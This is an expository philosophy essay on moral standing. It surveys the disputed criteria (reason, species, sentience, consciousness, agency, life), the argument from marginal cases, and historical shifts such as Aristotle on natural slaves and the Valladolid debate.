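# Moral standing when its criteria are disputed: whether the question can be settled and how to reason meanwhile

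## What moral standing is and what a criterion of it must do

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. This means that there are reasons to treat it in some ways and not in others, and that those reasons hold because of the being itself, whatever the consequences for anyone else. Philosophers also call this moral status or moral considerability. Almost everyone grants it to ordinary adult humans and denies it to bricks. Philosophers disagree about human embryos and fetuses, people who will never regain consciousness, other animals, plants, ecosystems and, in recent writing, robots. They disagree largely because they dispute what confers standing: reason, sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), agency, life, or membership of a species or community.

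Suppose someone dabs acid on a crab's claw, and the crab rubs the spot for several minutes but rubs it much less after a dose of anaesthetic. If the crab has moral standing, whoever applied the acid needs a justification because the crab matters for its own sake. If it has none, only someone else could have a complaint, such as the fishmonger who owned it.

The bioethics chapter *Moral Status* defines a thing as having moral standing if and only if moral agents have obligations about how to treat it and have those obligations for its sake. The second condition excludes a stranger's car, because wrecking it wrongs the stranger, not the car. The chapter adds that the obligations must rest on the thing's interests, which makes the definition no longer neutral. Someone who thinks that an ecosystem matters for its own sake, though it has no interests, may be mistaken but is not misusing words.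 A definition should leave that dispute open, and the two-part version does.

### What standing is not

Courts and legislatures confer legal personhood for their own purposes. A company can own property and sue in its own name, but hardly anyone thinks that dissolving it wrongs the company. A legislature could make crabs legal persons without any evidence that crabs matter for their own sake.

Moral agency is the ability to act on moral reasons and to answer for what one does. A newborn baby lacks it, but most people are certain that one can wrong a baby. The crab lacks it too and so cannot wrong the person with the acid, but this does not settle whether that person can wrong the crab. On some theories, however, one capacity, such as rational self-government, determines both who can wrong others and who can be wronged.

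Usefulness to others is easy to set aside when it is a market price, but harder when it is subtler. Immanuel Kant argued that cruelty to animals might make people cruel to one another. That may be a good reason to spare the crab, but only for the sake of other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* makes the general point that a reason to treat a being *as if* it had standing does not show that it has any.

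According to the same entry, the strength of the reasons for helping a being is not a reliable guide to its standing. A parent has an especially strong reason not to kill their own child, yet a stranger's child has no lower standing. The reasons that standing gives are impartial, meaning that they bind every moral agent, whatever their relation to the being. The size of the loss can also affect how strong a reason is. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer, who disagree about much else, both hold that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. A rescuer who saves a drowning swimmer instead of a crab may be responding to that difference, even if the two have equal standing.

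### Full moral status and lesser degrees

Full moral status is the highest degree of moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its core as a very strong presumption against interference. On this account, one may not kill a being with full moral status even to save several others like it, and if a catastrophe overrides the presumption, there is still reason to regret what one had to do. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid such beings and to treat them fairly. All who have full moral status have it equally. A crab might have a lesser status, either because the same reasons apply to it more weakly or because fewer of them apply (for instance, a presumption against causing it pain but none against killing it painlessly). Kant and Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, recognize no moral standing short of the full set of protections.

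Philosophers disagree about whether moral standing comes in degrees. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan argues against "unitarianism", his name for the view that similar harms count equally whoever suffers them. He reasons that the features underlying standing come in degrees, so without some special explanation we should expect beings with more of those features to count for more. (Kagan uses "standing" for counting at all and "status" for how much one counts; most authors treat the words as synonyms.) A review essay co-written by van der Deijl rejects two central premises of his argument. But Sebo (2019) observes in a review of Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less* that most of the debate has been about who counts at all, which is understandable while some people still deny that sentient beings matter for their own sake.

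### Ground, criterion and indicator

Someone who says "the crab matters because it feels pain, and you can tell from the rubbing" makes at least two claims, and it helps to have separate words for what they involve.

The *ground* of moral standing is the fact about a being that gives it standing. If sentience is the ground, a crab that feels pain when acid touches it has standing because it can feel.

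A *criterion* is a condition that someone proposes as necessary for standing, sufficient for it, or both. People usually propose the ground itself as the criterion, but the two can differ. If sentience were the ground, and all and only animals with a certain kind of nervous system happened to be sentient, then having that nervous system would sort every animal correctly but would not be what gives those animals standing. A criterion can therefore sort beings correctly without explaining why they have standing, and philosophers usually want the explanation too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that for most proposed grounds the literature does not address why that feature in particular should confer standing. The main exceptions are arguments about rational autonomy and about rudimentary capacities such as sentience.

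An *indicator* is observable evidence that a being meets a criterion. *Moral Status* lists three main kinds of evidence for mental states in animals: behaviour, neuroanatomy, and considerations about what evolutionary function a mental state would serve. Its behavioural example, which is similar to the imagined crab, is that fish show pain behaviour when researchers put a noxious chemical on their lips, and show less of it after morphine. The argument is by analogy with humans, who behave in much the same way and undoubtedly feel pain.

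John Danaher, a legal philosopher who works on the standing of robots, complains that people often conflate questions of this sort. In *What Matters for Moral Status*, he separates three of them: what grounds standing, what evidence there is that a being has the grounding property, and how one may infer the property from the evidence. He accepts his critic Jilles Smids's point that pain behaviour is good evidence of standing only for someone who already takes sentience to be the ground. The crab's rubbing of its sore claw therefore matters a great deal if sentience is the ground, but shows almost nothing if the ground is the ability to reason about what to do. If the ground is simply being alive, the crab has standing whether or not it rubs its claw.

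Danaher thinks this dependence is less of a problem than it seems. He argues that if moral standing is grounded in some mental property, then a being whose behaviour is varied and consistently like that of a being with recognised standing probably has that property, whichever it is. This is plausible for a creature that behaves like a human in most respects. It helps much less with a crab, whose behaviour might be evidence of pain but not of reflective reason, so we have to know which of the two matters.

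People can also agree on what gives a being moral standing and still disagree about what counts as evidence that a being has it. Henry Shevlin imagines a deep-sea slug that behaves as if in pain, but whose behaviour comes from mechanisms in its skin with no central nervous system behind them. He thinks the absence of that system defeats the slug's claim to moral standing. Danaher replies that this assumes what it needs to prove, and that behaviour is the better evidence. Both could still hold that moral standing depends on sentience.

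### Goodpaster's question

The American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster gave the search for a criterion its standard form in 1978, in an article called "On Being Morally Considerable". He started from a schema: for every moral agent A, X deserves moral consideration from A. His question was which conditions on X are necessary and sufficient for the schema to be true. He meant "consideration" broadly, as the most basic kind of practical respect, so that X might deserve it without having rights. He also kept the question apart from that of how much X counts when its claims conflict with others. (His own answer was that being alive is enough.)

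A condition is *necessary* if nothing has standing without it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it has standing. If sentience is sufficient and a crab is sentient, the crab has standing. If sentience is only necessary, a sentient crab may still lack standing because it fails some other condition. Excluding the crab for lack of sentience requires the claim that sentience is necessary. If sentience is only sufficient, the crab might have standing on other grounds. People fairly often overlook this and move from "beings that feel pain matter" to "this one feels none, so it does not matter".

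A condition is not necessary for moral standing if some being has standing without meeting it, and not sufficient if some being meets it but lacks standing. *Moral Status* uses the first kind of counterexample against the proposal that only persons have standing, where a person is a being with some understanding of its own life as a continuing story. In its example, someone beats a wild bird to death for no reason. Nobody owns the bird and no one will ever find out, so the act harms no other person's property or feelings. The act is still wrong, and the chapter concludes that the bird must have had standing although it was not a person.

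If a crab replaces the bird, the argument has the same form but persuades fewer people. The counterexample depends on a judgement about the case, so it doesn't work on people who don't share that judgement. Goodpaster's question has been so hard to answer in large part because the rival sides already disagree about many of the cases that could decide between criteria.

Knowing which beings have moral standing would also leave open much about how we should treat them. *Theories of Moral Considerability* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2022) points out that even if all sentient animals deserve consideration, it doesn't follow that eating them is wrong. That depends on whether animals have rights and on how to weigh their interests against those of others. A utilitarian who accepts that the crab has standing will count its pain, but may conclude that a large enough benefit to others outweighs it. Many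 non-utilitarians will say that there are reasons to act for the crab's sake that don't depend on this calculation and may conflict with its result.

### The properties argument and its two doubts

Most reasoning about standing fits into three lines:

1. Any being that has property P has moral standing.
2. This being has property P.
3. Therefore this being has moral standing.

If P is sentience and the being is a crab, this is the usual argument for sparing the crab. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) sets out the argument in this form to criticise it. Elsewhere he calls the method behind it the properties approach, in which one first decides which property confers standing and then checks whether a given being has it. On his reading, Singer and Regan agree entirely about this method but differ over whether the property is the capacity to suffer or being the "subject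 of a life".

The argument is valid, so whoever rejects the conclusion must reject a premise, and Coeckelbergh raises a doubt about each. Nobody can directly observe another being's inner states, so one may doubt that the crab has P. And nobody has a book of moral truths in which to look up which property confers standing, so one may doubt that P is the right property. (He concludes that philosophers should stop starting from properties, which is a much stronger claim than either doubt.)

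Better experiments on crabs could raise or lower confidence that crabs feel pain, but they could not show that feeling pain is what confers standing, because two people could accept every result and still disagree about that. When philosophers say the *criteria* of moral standing are disputed, they mainly mean the dispute over the first premise.

### Three senses in which the dispute might be settled

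"Can this be settled?" is ambiguous, and people who answer it differently are sometimes answering different questions.

The dispute can be settled *by discovery* if there is a correct criterion and people can come to know it. Coeckelbergh thinks the properties approach presupposes the first condition, that there is a single truth about each being's standing, and he does not share that presupposition. No one has yet produced an answer that is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys attempts to explain why infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status while most animals do not, and concludes that no existing account fully succeeds. This is evidence that the question is difficult, but it does not show that there is nothing to discover, since the right account may be one nobody has thought of yet, or may reject part of what these attempts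 set out to explain.

The question would be settled *by agreement* if informed people came to accept the same criterion. This is different from discovery, since people may reject an excellent argument for the right criterion or agree on a mistaken one. Agreement about a particular case is easy to overrate, because people can reach it from different criteria. Two people may both conclude that one should not burn crabs with acid, one because crabs feel pain and the other because crabs are alive. They will then disagree about seaweed, which is alive but probably feels no pain.

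The question would be settled *by rule* if people adopted a workable standard for conduct while still disagreeing about what confers standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one argument for such a standard. Even if some humans lack full moral status, it might be wise to treat being human as sufficient for it, because a simple and stable test is hard to misread. If everyone set their own threshold, some would set it too high and mistreat vulnerable people who do have full moral status. Such a rule can be a good one without being a true account of standing, because its merits are that people can apply it and that its errors are tolerable.

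A town's restaurants could agree to stun crabs before boiling them. One cook might sign the agreement because she thinks crabs suffer. Another might think they feel nothing, but sign because his customers would object if he didn't. His reason has nothing to do with the crab's own sake, so every restaurant could follow the rule even if half the cooks denied that crabs have any moral standing.

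## The rival properties and the cases that divide them

The two cooks disagree about crabs, but each accepts that the other has moral standing. An ordinary adult human reasons, feels, makes plans, is alive and belongs to the human species, so every serious criterion gives her moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* observes that many theorists start from her and pick out one or more of her attributes as what matters. But because she has all of them, her case can't show which ones matter. Only beings that have some of the attributes and lack others can show that, and those are the beings people disagree about.

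### Reason and species membership

Kant held that what demands respect is autonomy, the capacity to set oneself ends by practical reasoning. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, argues roughly that someone who chooses an end for a reason treats it as worth pursuing, and that it is worth pursuing because a rational being chose it. The chooser must therefore regard her own power of rational choice as the source of the value of everything she chooses, and consistency requires her to value the same power in others. But it is doubtful that being chosen is what makes an end worth pursuing. A person with toothache seems to want relief because the pain is bad, and it would be bad whether or not she had chosen anything.

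A newborn baby, who does not set ends by reasoning, is the hardest case for the view. Kant recognised no lesser standing, so on a strict reading the baby has none. Defenders of the view usually respond by counting the potential to reason. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we give extra lessons to children who could become great musicians, so potential may count for something. But counting potential still gives no standing to a human with a severe and permanent cognitive impairment who never had the capacity to reason.

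Allen Wood, another Kantian, extends respect for reason to its fragments and preconditions, such as having desires and preferences. As Garthoff explains in *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, animals with these capacities then have standing of their own, but that standing derives from how the capacities relate to full rationality. Wood's view includes the baby, but it also includes the pig, apparently on the same footing, which is more than many Kantians wanted.

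If moral standing depends on being human, every human has it, and no one's mental abilities need to be tested. But if there were Martians as intelligent as we are, this criterion would give a severely impaired Martian and a human with the same limited mind different standing for no evident reason. Its defenders can amend it so that standing depends on belonging to a species whose members characteristically reason.

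Jeff McMahan tests the amended version by imagining that scientists enhance some chimpanzees until they reason as well as humans do. If these "Superchimps" came to outnumber the ordinary ones, the norm for chimpanzees would change, and every ordinary chimpanzee would gain status without itself changing. A defender can reply that a species norm is not a statistical average, which answers this version of the case but not a second, in which the Superchimps become a separate species. An impaired Superchimp might then have exactly the abilities of an ordinary chimpanzee but have full moral status while the chimpanzee did not.

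### Sentience and being the subject of a life

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question to ask about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. In his modern version of this view, Peter Singer argues that a being has interests only if it can feel something good or bad, and that there is no good reason to discount its interest in avoiding pain because of its species or intelligence. He concludes that equal interests should count equally.

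This doesn't require treating humans and pigs alike, since a human usually loses more by dying. But a baby who will die of a disease before she develops any sophisticated abilities loses about as much by being killed as a dog with a similar mind and a similar time left to live. Most people think the baby has much stronger protection against being killed, which is hard to explain if only the interests at stake matter.

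Tom Regan wanted a property that would support rights, not just require that a being's interests be counted in a calculation. He proposed being the *subject of a life*, which involves having beliefs, desires, memory, some sense of the future, feelings, and a welfare of one's own that makes life go better or worse. The proposal is attractive because a right protects someone, and a subject of a life is recognisably someone. But a creature that felt pain moment by moment and remembered and expected nothing would hardly be the subject of a life, yet burning it for fun still seems to wrong it. Regan can allow this because he offered the property as sufficient and left open whether it was necessary, though something else must then explain the creature's standing.

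### Minds without good or bad feelings

The philosopher David Chalmers describes a "Vulcan", a conscious being with thoughts, perceptions and goals who never feels pleasure, pain, joy or sorrow. If standing required sentience, it would be permissible to kill any number of Vulcans to give some sentient being a small benefit. Chalmers finds this monstrous and thinks consciousness itself is what matters.

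Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, shares the reaction but doubts the explanation. He imagines an animal fixed to the sea floor whose whole mental life is a single unvarying experience, perhaps of a low, muffled tone. He isn't sure it matters more than an unconscious organism growing beside it, and if it does, the difference can't be large. So Vulcans must have something else that matters. Chalmers could answer that Vulcans are more conscious than the animal, but many philosophers deny that it makes sense to call one creature more phenomenally conscious than another.

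The missing element might be agency, meaning having and pursuing goals. Kagan thinks that even fairly simple agency is enough, and that agency doesn't require consciousness. In his example, a scientist captures a member of a civilisation of non-conscious robots and prepares to dissect it while its mother begs her to stop. He thinks that going ahead would be horrendous. He may be right, but the example is a poor test because readers may be responding to the mother's signs of distress rather than to the robots' goals.

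Mogensen makes a more careful case for a more demanding kind of agency. His example is Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is worth doing, and acts on them. She is well enough informed about her situation, and nobody has manipulated her into holding her values. But she has no emotions, moods, pleasures or pains.

He first argues that nothing can be good or bad for Artemis. Most theories of welfare require feeling. Hedonism requires it by definition. The view that people benefit from getting what they desire also requires it if, as he thinks, the relevant desires involve some warmth towards their object. These theories rest on the idea that something can be good for someone only if they have some feeling about it, and Artemis has no feelings about anything.

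He then argues that this doesn't stop her from governing herself. The philosopher Warren Quinn once described a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't enjoy doing it and doesn't think that any good comes of it. The man's disposition explains what he does without making it sensible. A feeling could supply what is missing, but so could a judgement that the action is worthwhile, and Artemis makes such judgements. (The example also counts against treating any tendency to bring about a result as agency of the kind that matters.)

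Mogensen must still show that one can wrong Artemis. Some duties to other people seem to concern respect for their choices rather than their welfare. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if it would do him good and he would never notice. Killing someone old and depressed likewise seems no less wrong than killing someone young and happy, who has much more to lose. If respect for self-government explains this, it also explains why one may not kill Vulcans to give hamsters treats. Mogensen concludes that there are two grounds of standing, welfare and autonomy, and that a being can have autonomy without welfare.

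Mogensen acknowledges assuming that some duties of respect exist, which a utilitarian will reject. Others will accept that one can wrong Artemis but say that she does have a welfare, because achieving one's goals is good for one whether or not one feels anything. He thinks it matters whether they are right, because a person's own needs give others reasons to help that her other projects do not. For example, someone who asks for money for medicine has a claim on us that she would lack if she wanted it for her church.

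The argument supports standing for a Vulcan much better than for an agent with no consciousness, a case Mogensen leaves open. He is suspicious of the idea that autonomy counts only in conscious beings, since the same interference would then matter in one being and not in another. But he also finds it plausible that a being needs conscious perception to have justified beliefs about its surroundings, in which case a non-conscious Artemis may be impossible.

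### Life

Goodpaster thought that all these criteria are too narrow. Plants need light and water, and things can go well or badly for them. He argued that sentience evolved because it helps some organisms stay alive, so it would be odd if sentience conferred standing but the life it serves did not. This explains where sentience came from, but a capacity can matter for reasons unrelated to its origin.

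A tree is an obvious counterexample, and a bacterium is a better one, since most people think that nobody wrongs a bacterium by washing their hands. Goodpaster could say that bacteria have standing but count for very little. Those who hold that all living things have *equal* standing can't say that, and need principles for deciding between a patient and the organisms infecting her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they must also justify those principles without appealing to differences in status, since they hold that there are none.

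### Six beings and seven criteria

The table shows what follows if each criterion is both necessary and sufficient for having any standing at all. The impaired adult is conscious and can feel but has never been able to reason about what to do. The being that feels nothing good or bad is a Vulcan, and the non-conscious agent is one of Kagan's robots.

| Criterion | Infant | Adult with severe cognitive impairment | Pig | Tree | Conscious being that feels nothing good or bad | Non-conscious agent with complex goals |
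|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational or moral capacities | No | No | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Membership of the human species | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Sentience | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Being the subject of a life | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No |
| Consciousness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agency or preferences, even simple ones | Probably | Probably | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
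| Life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some philosophers combine these properties. McMahan, for instance, thinks that every sentient being has some moral status and that sophisticated capacities raise it. This avoids the implication that a baby has no moral status.

The columns for the infant and the pig are nearly the same. Species membership is the only criterion in the table that favours the infant, and the only one unrelated to what the individual can feel, think or do.

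### The argument from marginal cases

That pattern causes trouble for a set of beliefs that many people hold together:

1. All infants and all severely cognitively impaired humans have full moral status.
2. Most animals do not have it.
3. A being's moral status depends on its own individual capacities.
4. No capacity separates all of these humans from those animals.

If status depends on individual capacities, a general difference in status needs a difference in capacity to explain it. According to the first two claims, there is such a difference in status, and according to the fourth, no capacity explains it. So at least one claim is false, though any three are consistent. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, though some object to the name because it implies that disabled people and babies are at the margins of humanity.

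Anyone who gives up the first claim can keep a criterion such as self-awareness or autonomy and apply it consistently. McMahan does this. He would close most of the gap between animals and the most severely impaired humans by treating animals much better, but he also accepts that these humans have a somewhat lower status than tradition gives them. They would therefore lack protections that others have. If society went on permitting painful experiments on chimpanzees, it would be hard to say why it should forbid the same experiments on humans with similar abilities.

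One way to soften this is to say that parents must treat an impaired child as their equal, and that everyone else must respect the parents' duty. But then a child whose relatives die or abandon her loses most of her protection. Another is to presume that every human has full moral status, because people so easily underestimate what a disabled person can understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes a presumption of this kind, but concedes that if tests of cognitive capacity became reliable enough, excluding some humans would count as moral progress.

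Regan gives up the second claim. He holds that animals that are subjects of a life have the same basic rights as we do, so most farming and animal research gravely violates rights. Many people find this conclusion unbelievable, but it is coherent, and Regan welcomed it. It is harder to explain why one should still save a human before a dog. Regan's answer is that the human loses much more by dying. But if the size of the loss also determines how wrong it is to kill, then killing a young woman is a greater wrong than killing an old woman, which many who believe in equal status deny.

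Others reject the third claim. T. M. Scanlon, whose theory derives moral duties from principles that nobody could reasonably reject, says that the tie of birth gives us good reason to extend full status to humans who lack the usual capacities. But a visiting Martian has no such tie, so on this account it has no such reason to spare a human baby. If moral standing gives reasons to everyone, kinship by itself doesn't explain it. A standard based on what is normal for the species would apply to the Martian too, but it faces the objection about Superchimps. McMahan calls it a sort of alchemy because it turns facts about some individuals into moral demands on behalf of others.

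Cora Diamond, a philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, thinks it is a mistake to look for a property that confers moral standing. In her view, people learn that humans are given names and are not eaten, even when dead, as part of learning what a human being is; they don't infer it from noticing that someone is human. Bernard Williams adds that we have no standpoint outside human concerns from which to rank beings. These are plausible accounts of how people think, but they are less helpful when people who share the concept of a human being disagree about what it covers, as they do about early embryos. A critic can also still ask whether drawing the line at humans is justified.

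The fourth claim seems to be a matter of fact, and several philosophers have looked for a capacity that would refute it. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum suggest one. When a baby plays at returning smiles with a parent who is raising her to be a reasoning adult, she is already following rules, though incompletely, just as a beginner pressing single keys is already learning to play the piano. A dog that joins in a game isn't doing this, because nobody can reasonably raise a dog with that aim. The account also covers many impaired humans, since a carer can be guided by the same aim even when the person will never achieve it. But it leaves out those who can't take part even in that way, and it shows only that the others have a higher status than dogs, not that they have *full* status.

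S. Matthew Liao proposes the genetic basis for moral agency instead. Nearly every human has it, but so does nearly every embryo. Kagan appeals to the fact that an impaired human *could have had* the usual capacities. David DeGrazia asks in reply why anyone should get a higher status to compensate for the bad luck of lacking a property they could have had.

Philosophers also dispute whether the fourth claim applies to anyone. Eva Kittay says we have no good reason to assume that any actual human lacks the relevant capacities altogether. McMahan answers that these capacities develop gradually before and after birth, so some people's development has very probably stopped before the capacities appeared. Even if Kittay is right, we still have to account for infants and ask what we would owe to a human who did lack the capacities.

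### Why a counterexample rarely ends the dispute

Most philosophers who argue from cases in this way are using a method called reflective equilibrium, which Lovering (2004) describes clearly in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*. They provisionally accept their moral judgements about particular kinds of action, giving more weight to those that seem clear or forceful, and then look for more general principles that would make those judgements correct. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, they have to revise or reject one of them. The most basic principles are meant to hold whatever the facts are, so Martians and Vulcans are fair tests of them even if none exist.

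The method requires a person to remove the conflict but includes no rule for choosing which claims to revise. Suppose Ruth considers the four claims one at a time and is 99 per cent confident of the first, 90 per cent of the second, 60 per cent of the third and 85 per cent of the fourth. At most three of them can be true, so her confidence should add up to no more than 300 per cent, but it adds up to 334. She can fix this by lowering her confidence in the third claim to 26 per cent, and she concludes that status does not depend on individual capacities.

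Omar starts with 80, 50, 95 and 85, which add up to 310. He lowers his confidence in the second claim to 40 and concludes that many animals probably have full moral status. Each has removed the inconsistency by lowering their confidence in the claim they trusted least. Ruth may point out that Omar's view gives a pig the same moral status as a baby, but he has already accepted that consequence.

In real disputes, as with the wild bird, the people who hold a criterion often don't share the judgement that would refute it. Critics object that Michael Tooley's criterion of self-awareness would permit the killing of newborn babies, and Tooley has defended infanticide. Critics of Regan object that his view would condemn most animal research, and Regan thinks it should. Goodpaster knew that his criterion included trees.

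A counterexample can eliminate a criterion when the criterion's own supporters find what it implies unacceptable. Hardly anyone who considers intelligent Martians still thinks that being human is *necessary* for full moral status, because people on all sides can see that such Martians would matter. People agree less about infants and pigs, so those cases are less able to eliminate a criterion.

Philosophers also disagree about how much a strong conviction should count. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argue that we are more certain that all humans are morally equal, and superior to other animals, than we could be of any argument to the contrary, so we may reject such an argument before finding its flaw. McMahan holds that even our firmest convictions must be open to criticism, especially when they conflict with others we hold just as deeply. Singer gives such convictions no presumptive authority,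 so he could accept that Ruth had carried out the whole procedure correctly and still deny that her result was any evidence of the truth.

### Warren's several principles

If each criterion captures only part of moral standing, one might stop looking for a single condition. Mary Anne Warren came to this view through the debate about abortion. In *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973), she imagined a space traveller who meets utterly unfamiliar beings and must decide whether they are people with full moral rights. She thought a rough list of the basic criteria of personhood would be enough, along with some idea of how many of them a being has to meet.

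In a 1997 book she went further and defended several principles of moral status. Being alive gives an organism a little protection, and sentience gives it more. Moral agents have full and equal rights, and sentient humans who are not moral agents have the same rights as far as their capacities allow. Animals and plants can also gain status from their role in an ecosystem, and animals can gain it from belonging to a community with humans. People should, within limits, respect one another's views about what has standing.

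Warren's list fits common opinion better than any single criterion does. It gives a tree some moral status, a pig more, and a baby the same status as her parents. To make the baby and her parents equal, Warren holds that status rises with a being's relevant properties until it reaches a maximum, after which further properties add nothing. Where to put that threshold is a separate problem. Lovering argues against her two main arguments for the maximum.

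The first is practical, since few people could live well without the security of equal basic rights. But Warren accepts that a being with moral status matters for its own sake, so a benefit to humans is the wrong kind of reason for granting that status. Lovering adds that if human flourishing can justify granting status, a racist could claim that the flourishing of white people justifies granting it only to them. Warren can answer that all normal adults are moral agents, whatever their race, and that moral agency takes priority. This answer doesn't protect babies, who are not moral agents and, on Lovering's reading, owe their full status partly to practical considerations.

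A defender of Warren could appeal to her last principle and say that the racist must respect what the parents of other babies think about their children. That would protect most babies, but it would do little for an unwanted one. I think this is the more damaging of the two objections, since Warren's purpose was to secure equal status for exactly these humans.

The second argument is that a maximum explains why we think a person owes more to a chimpanzee than to a mouse, but no more to a clever adult than to a dull one. Lovering replies with a being he calls "quasigod", whose consciousness, reason and other relevant properties are millions of times greater than ours. If someone had to destroy either quasigod or an extraterrestrial with roughly human capacities, Warren's principle implies that the fair way to choose would be to toss a coin. Lovering finds this strongly counterintuitive. Others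 will accept it, so the case divides people as the infant and the pig did.

He also asks whether one would toss a coin between a stranger and a relative. This is weaker evidence, since reasons based on family ties do not reflect standing.

### English's cluster

In *Abortion and the Concept of a Person*, English (1975) thought that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines a person. She noticed that opponents of abortion tend to propose sufficient conditions that fetuses meet, while its defenders propose necessary conditions that fetuses fail. Both sides assume that such a definition exists. She instead treated the concept as a cluster of typical features, some biological (human descent, a certain body), some psychological (sentience, a concept of oneself), and others rational, social or legal. An irrational human is still a person, and an advanced robot might have most of the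 features without being one.

A fetus has few of these features, a newborn baby has many more, and a two-year-old more again. English concluded that a fetus falls in a border region where there is no conclusive answer to whether it is a person. She then argued that much of the moral question doesn't depend on that answer. Even if the fetus is a person, abortion may be permissible in many cases, for the same reason that one may kill an innocent attacker hypnotised by a mad scientist if that is the only way to avoid serious injury. Even if it is not a person, it doesn't follow that one may do anything to it, any more than to a dog or a wild bird.

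This is a convincing account of how people use the word "person", but a less convincing account of what gives a being standing. English's list includes being counted in the census and having the protection of the law. Societies give these to beings they already recognise as persons, so they can hardly be what makes a being matter. Anyone using the cluster to decide how to treat a pig must first remove the features that are only signs or results of personhood, and people will disagree about which those are.

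### From choosing a property to weighing several

A plural view can settle some disputes by treating sentience and autonomy as each sufficient for standing. Neither is then necessary, so we can say that a Vulcan matters without denying that a pig does. Some philosophers complain that such a view lacks unity because it offers unconnected routes to the same status. That would be a serious fault if we had reason to expect a single explanation, but several different things may matter.

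The disagreement returns when the grounds favour different beings. Suppose two people accept that sentience, cognitive sophistication and membership of a human community all add to a being's status, and they can rescue either a family's elderly dog or a wild chimpanzee. If one gives more weight to community and the other to cognitive sophistication, the first will save the dog and the second the chimpanzee, even if they agree on every fact about the animals and on which properties matter. To test their weightings against further cases, they will need shared judgements about those cases, which rival defenders of single criteria lacked.

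Mogensen's pluralism requires less weighing because his two grounds support different duties. Welfare gives others reason to help a being, and autonomy gives them reason not to interfere with it. One can relieve a pig's pain and leave Artemis to run her own life without deciding which of them counts for more. But if the only way to save a herd of pigs from a fire were to force Artemis to help, one would have to weigh her freedom against the pigs' pain, and knowing that both grounds are genuine would not settle how to do that.

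## Changes in the accepted criteria over time and what they show

The judgements that philosophers use to test criteria have changed a great deal. Aristotle thought that some people were born to be slaves, and hardly anyone now agrees. Some writers infer from changes like this that our own criteria are probably mistaken too. Others infer that criteria mostly protect the people who set them, or that moral concern is growing in the right direction. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on what changed.

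C. S. Lewis gave a useful example, which Gwern quotes in *The Narrowing Circle*. People in England used to execute witches and no longer do. Lewis thought this was no moral advance, because they had simply stopped believing in witches. If there really were people who killed their neighbours with powers from the devil, he said, we would still think they deserved to die. (Opponents of the death penalty would disagree, but not because of anything special about witches.)

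The same test works for moral standing. We suppose that earlier people's factual beliefs were true and ask whether we would then accept what they did. If we would, the criterion has stayed the same and only its *application*, the belief about who meets it, has changed. If we would still object, the criterion has changed, or at least our view of what one may do to those who fail it.

### Aristotle on natural slaves

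In *Politics*, Aristotle describes a slave by nature as someone who can follow reasoning but lacks the power to reason, whereas animals cannot even follow it. He thought that such a person does better under a master, much as tame animals do better under human rule, and that master and slave therefore have the same interest. So he did not put natural slaves wholly outside moral concern, but he used his criterion to determine who could be another person's property.

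Some of Aristotle's contemporaries held that slavery exists only by law and is unjust. He conceded part of this, since a man captured in war may be a slave in law without being one by nature. He also admitted that one can't tell by looking who is a slave by nature. Nature is supposed to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, but bodies and souls often don't match, so he had no reliable indicator of who met his criterion.

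Aristotle was wrong to think that a large class of people could understand a plan but not make one. We also reject his principle that Greeks could rightly enslave such people. A brain injury could leave a woman in this condition, and nobody now thinks that another person could rightly own her, however well he looked after her.

### The dispute at Valladolid

In April 1550 the emperor Charles V halted Spanish conquests in the Americas because he had scruples about them. As History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People* recounts, a panel of more than a dozen theologians and officials gathered at Valladolid to hear two opponents, the humanist scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda and the Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas. Both wanted to convert the indigenous peoples to Christianity, but they disagreed about whether Spain could first subdue them by war.

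Sepúlveda had translated Aristotle's *Politics* and took his criterion from it. Columbia College's *The New World* includes excerpts from a dialogue he wrote in 1544, in which his spokesman holds that people who are slow to understand are slaves by nature, and that their natural masters may make war on them if they refuse to obey. He puts the Indians in this class. Mexico had cities, commerce and elected kings, which was an obvious difficulty for this view. Sepúlveda answered that these things prove only that the Mexicans are not bears or monkeys and "are not totally lacking in reason". He also argued that their institutions showed they were born to serve, because by his account they obeyed their kings willingly and owned no house or field that they could leave to their heirs.

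Las Casas mainly attacked the way Sepúlveda applied the criterion. In the written replies that Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023) translate in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*, he distinguishes four kinds of barbarian and assigns the Indians to the kind who merely speak a foreign language. He says that they govern themselves by just laws and have quickly learned grammar, logic and music, and that Sepúlveda could have found this out by asking the missionaries. He adds that a Roman historian once called the Spaniards barbarous, and asks whether the Romans would have been right to divide them among tyrants and work them to death in the mines.

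Las Casas also argues, in *In Defense of the Indians* (translated in 1974), that even if the Indians had no keenness of mind, they would not be obliged to submit to more intelligent people. He holds that natural law requires people to be virtuous, but that nobody may make war on them for falling short unless they rebel or harm others.

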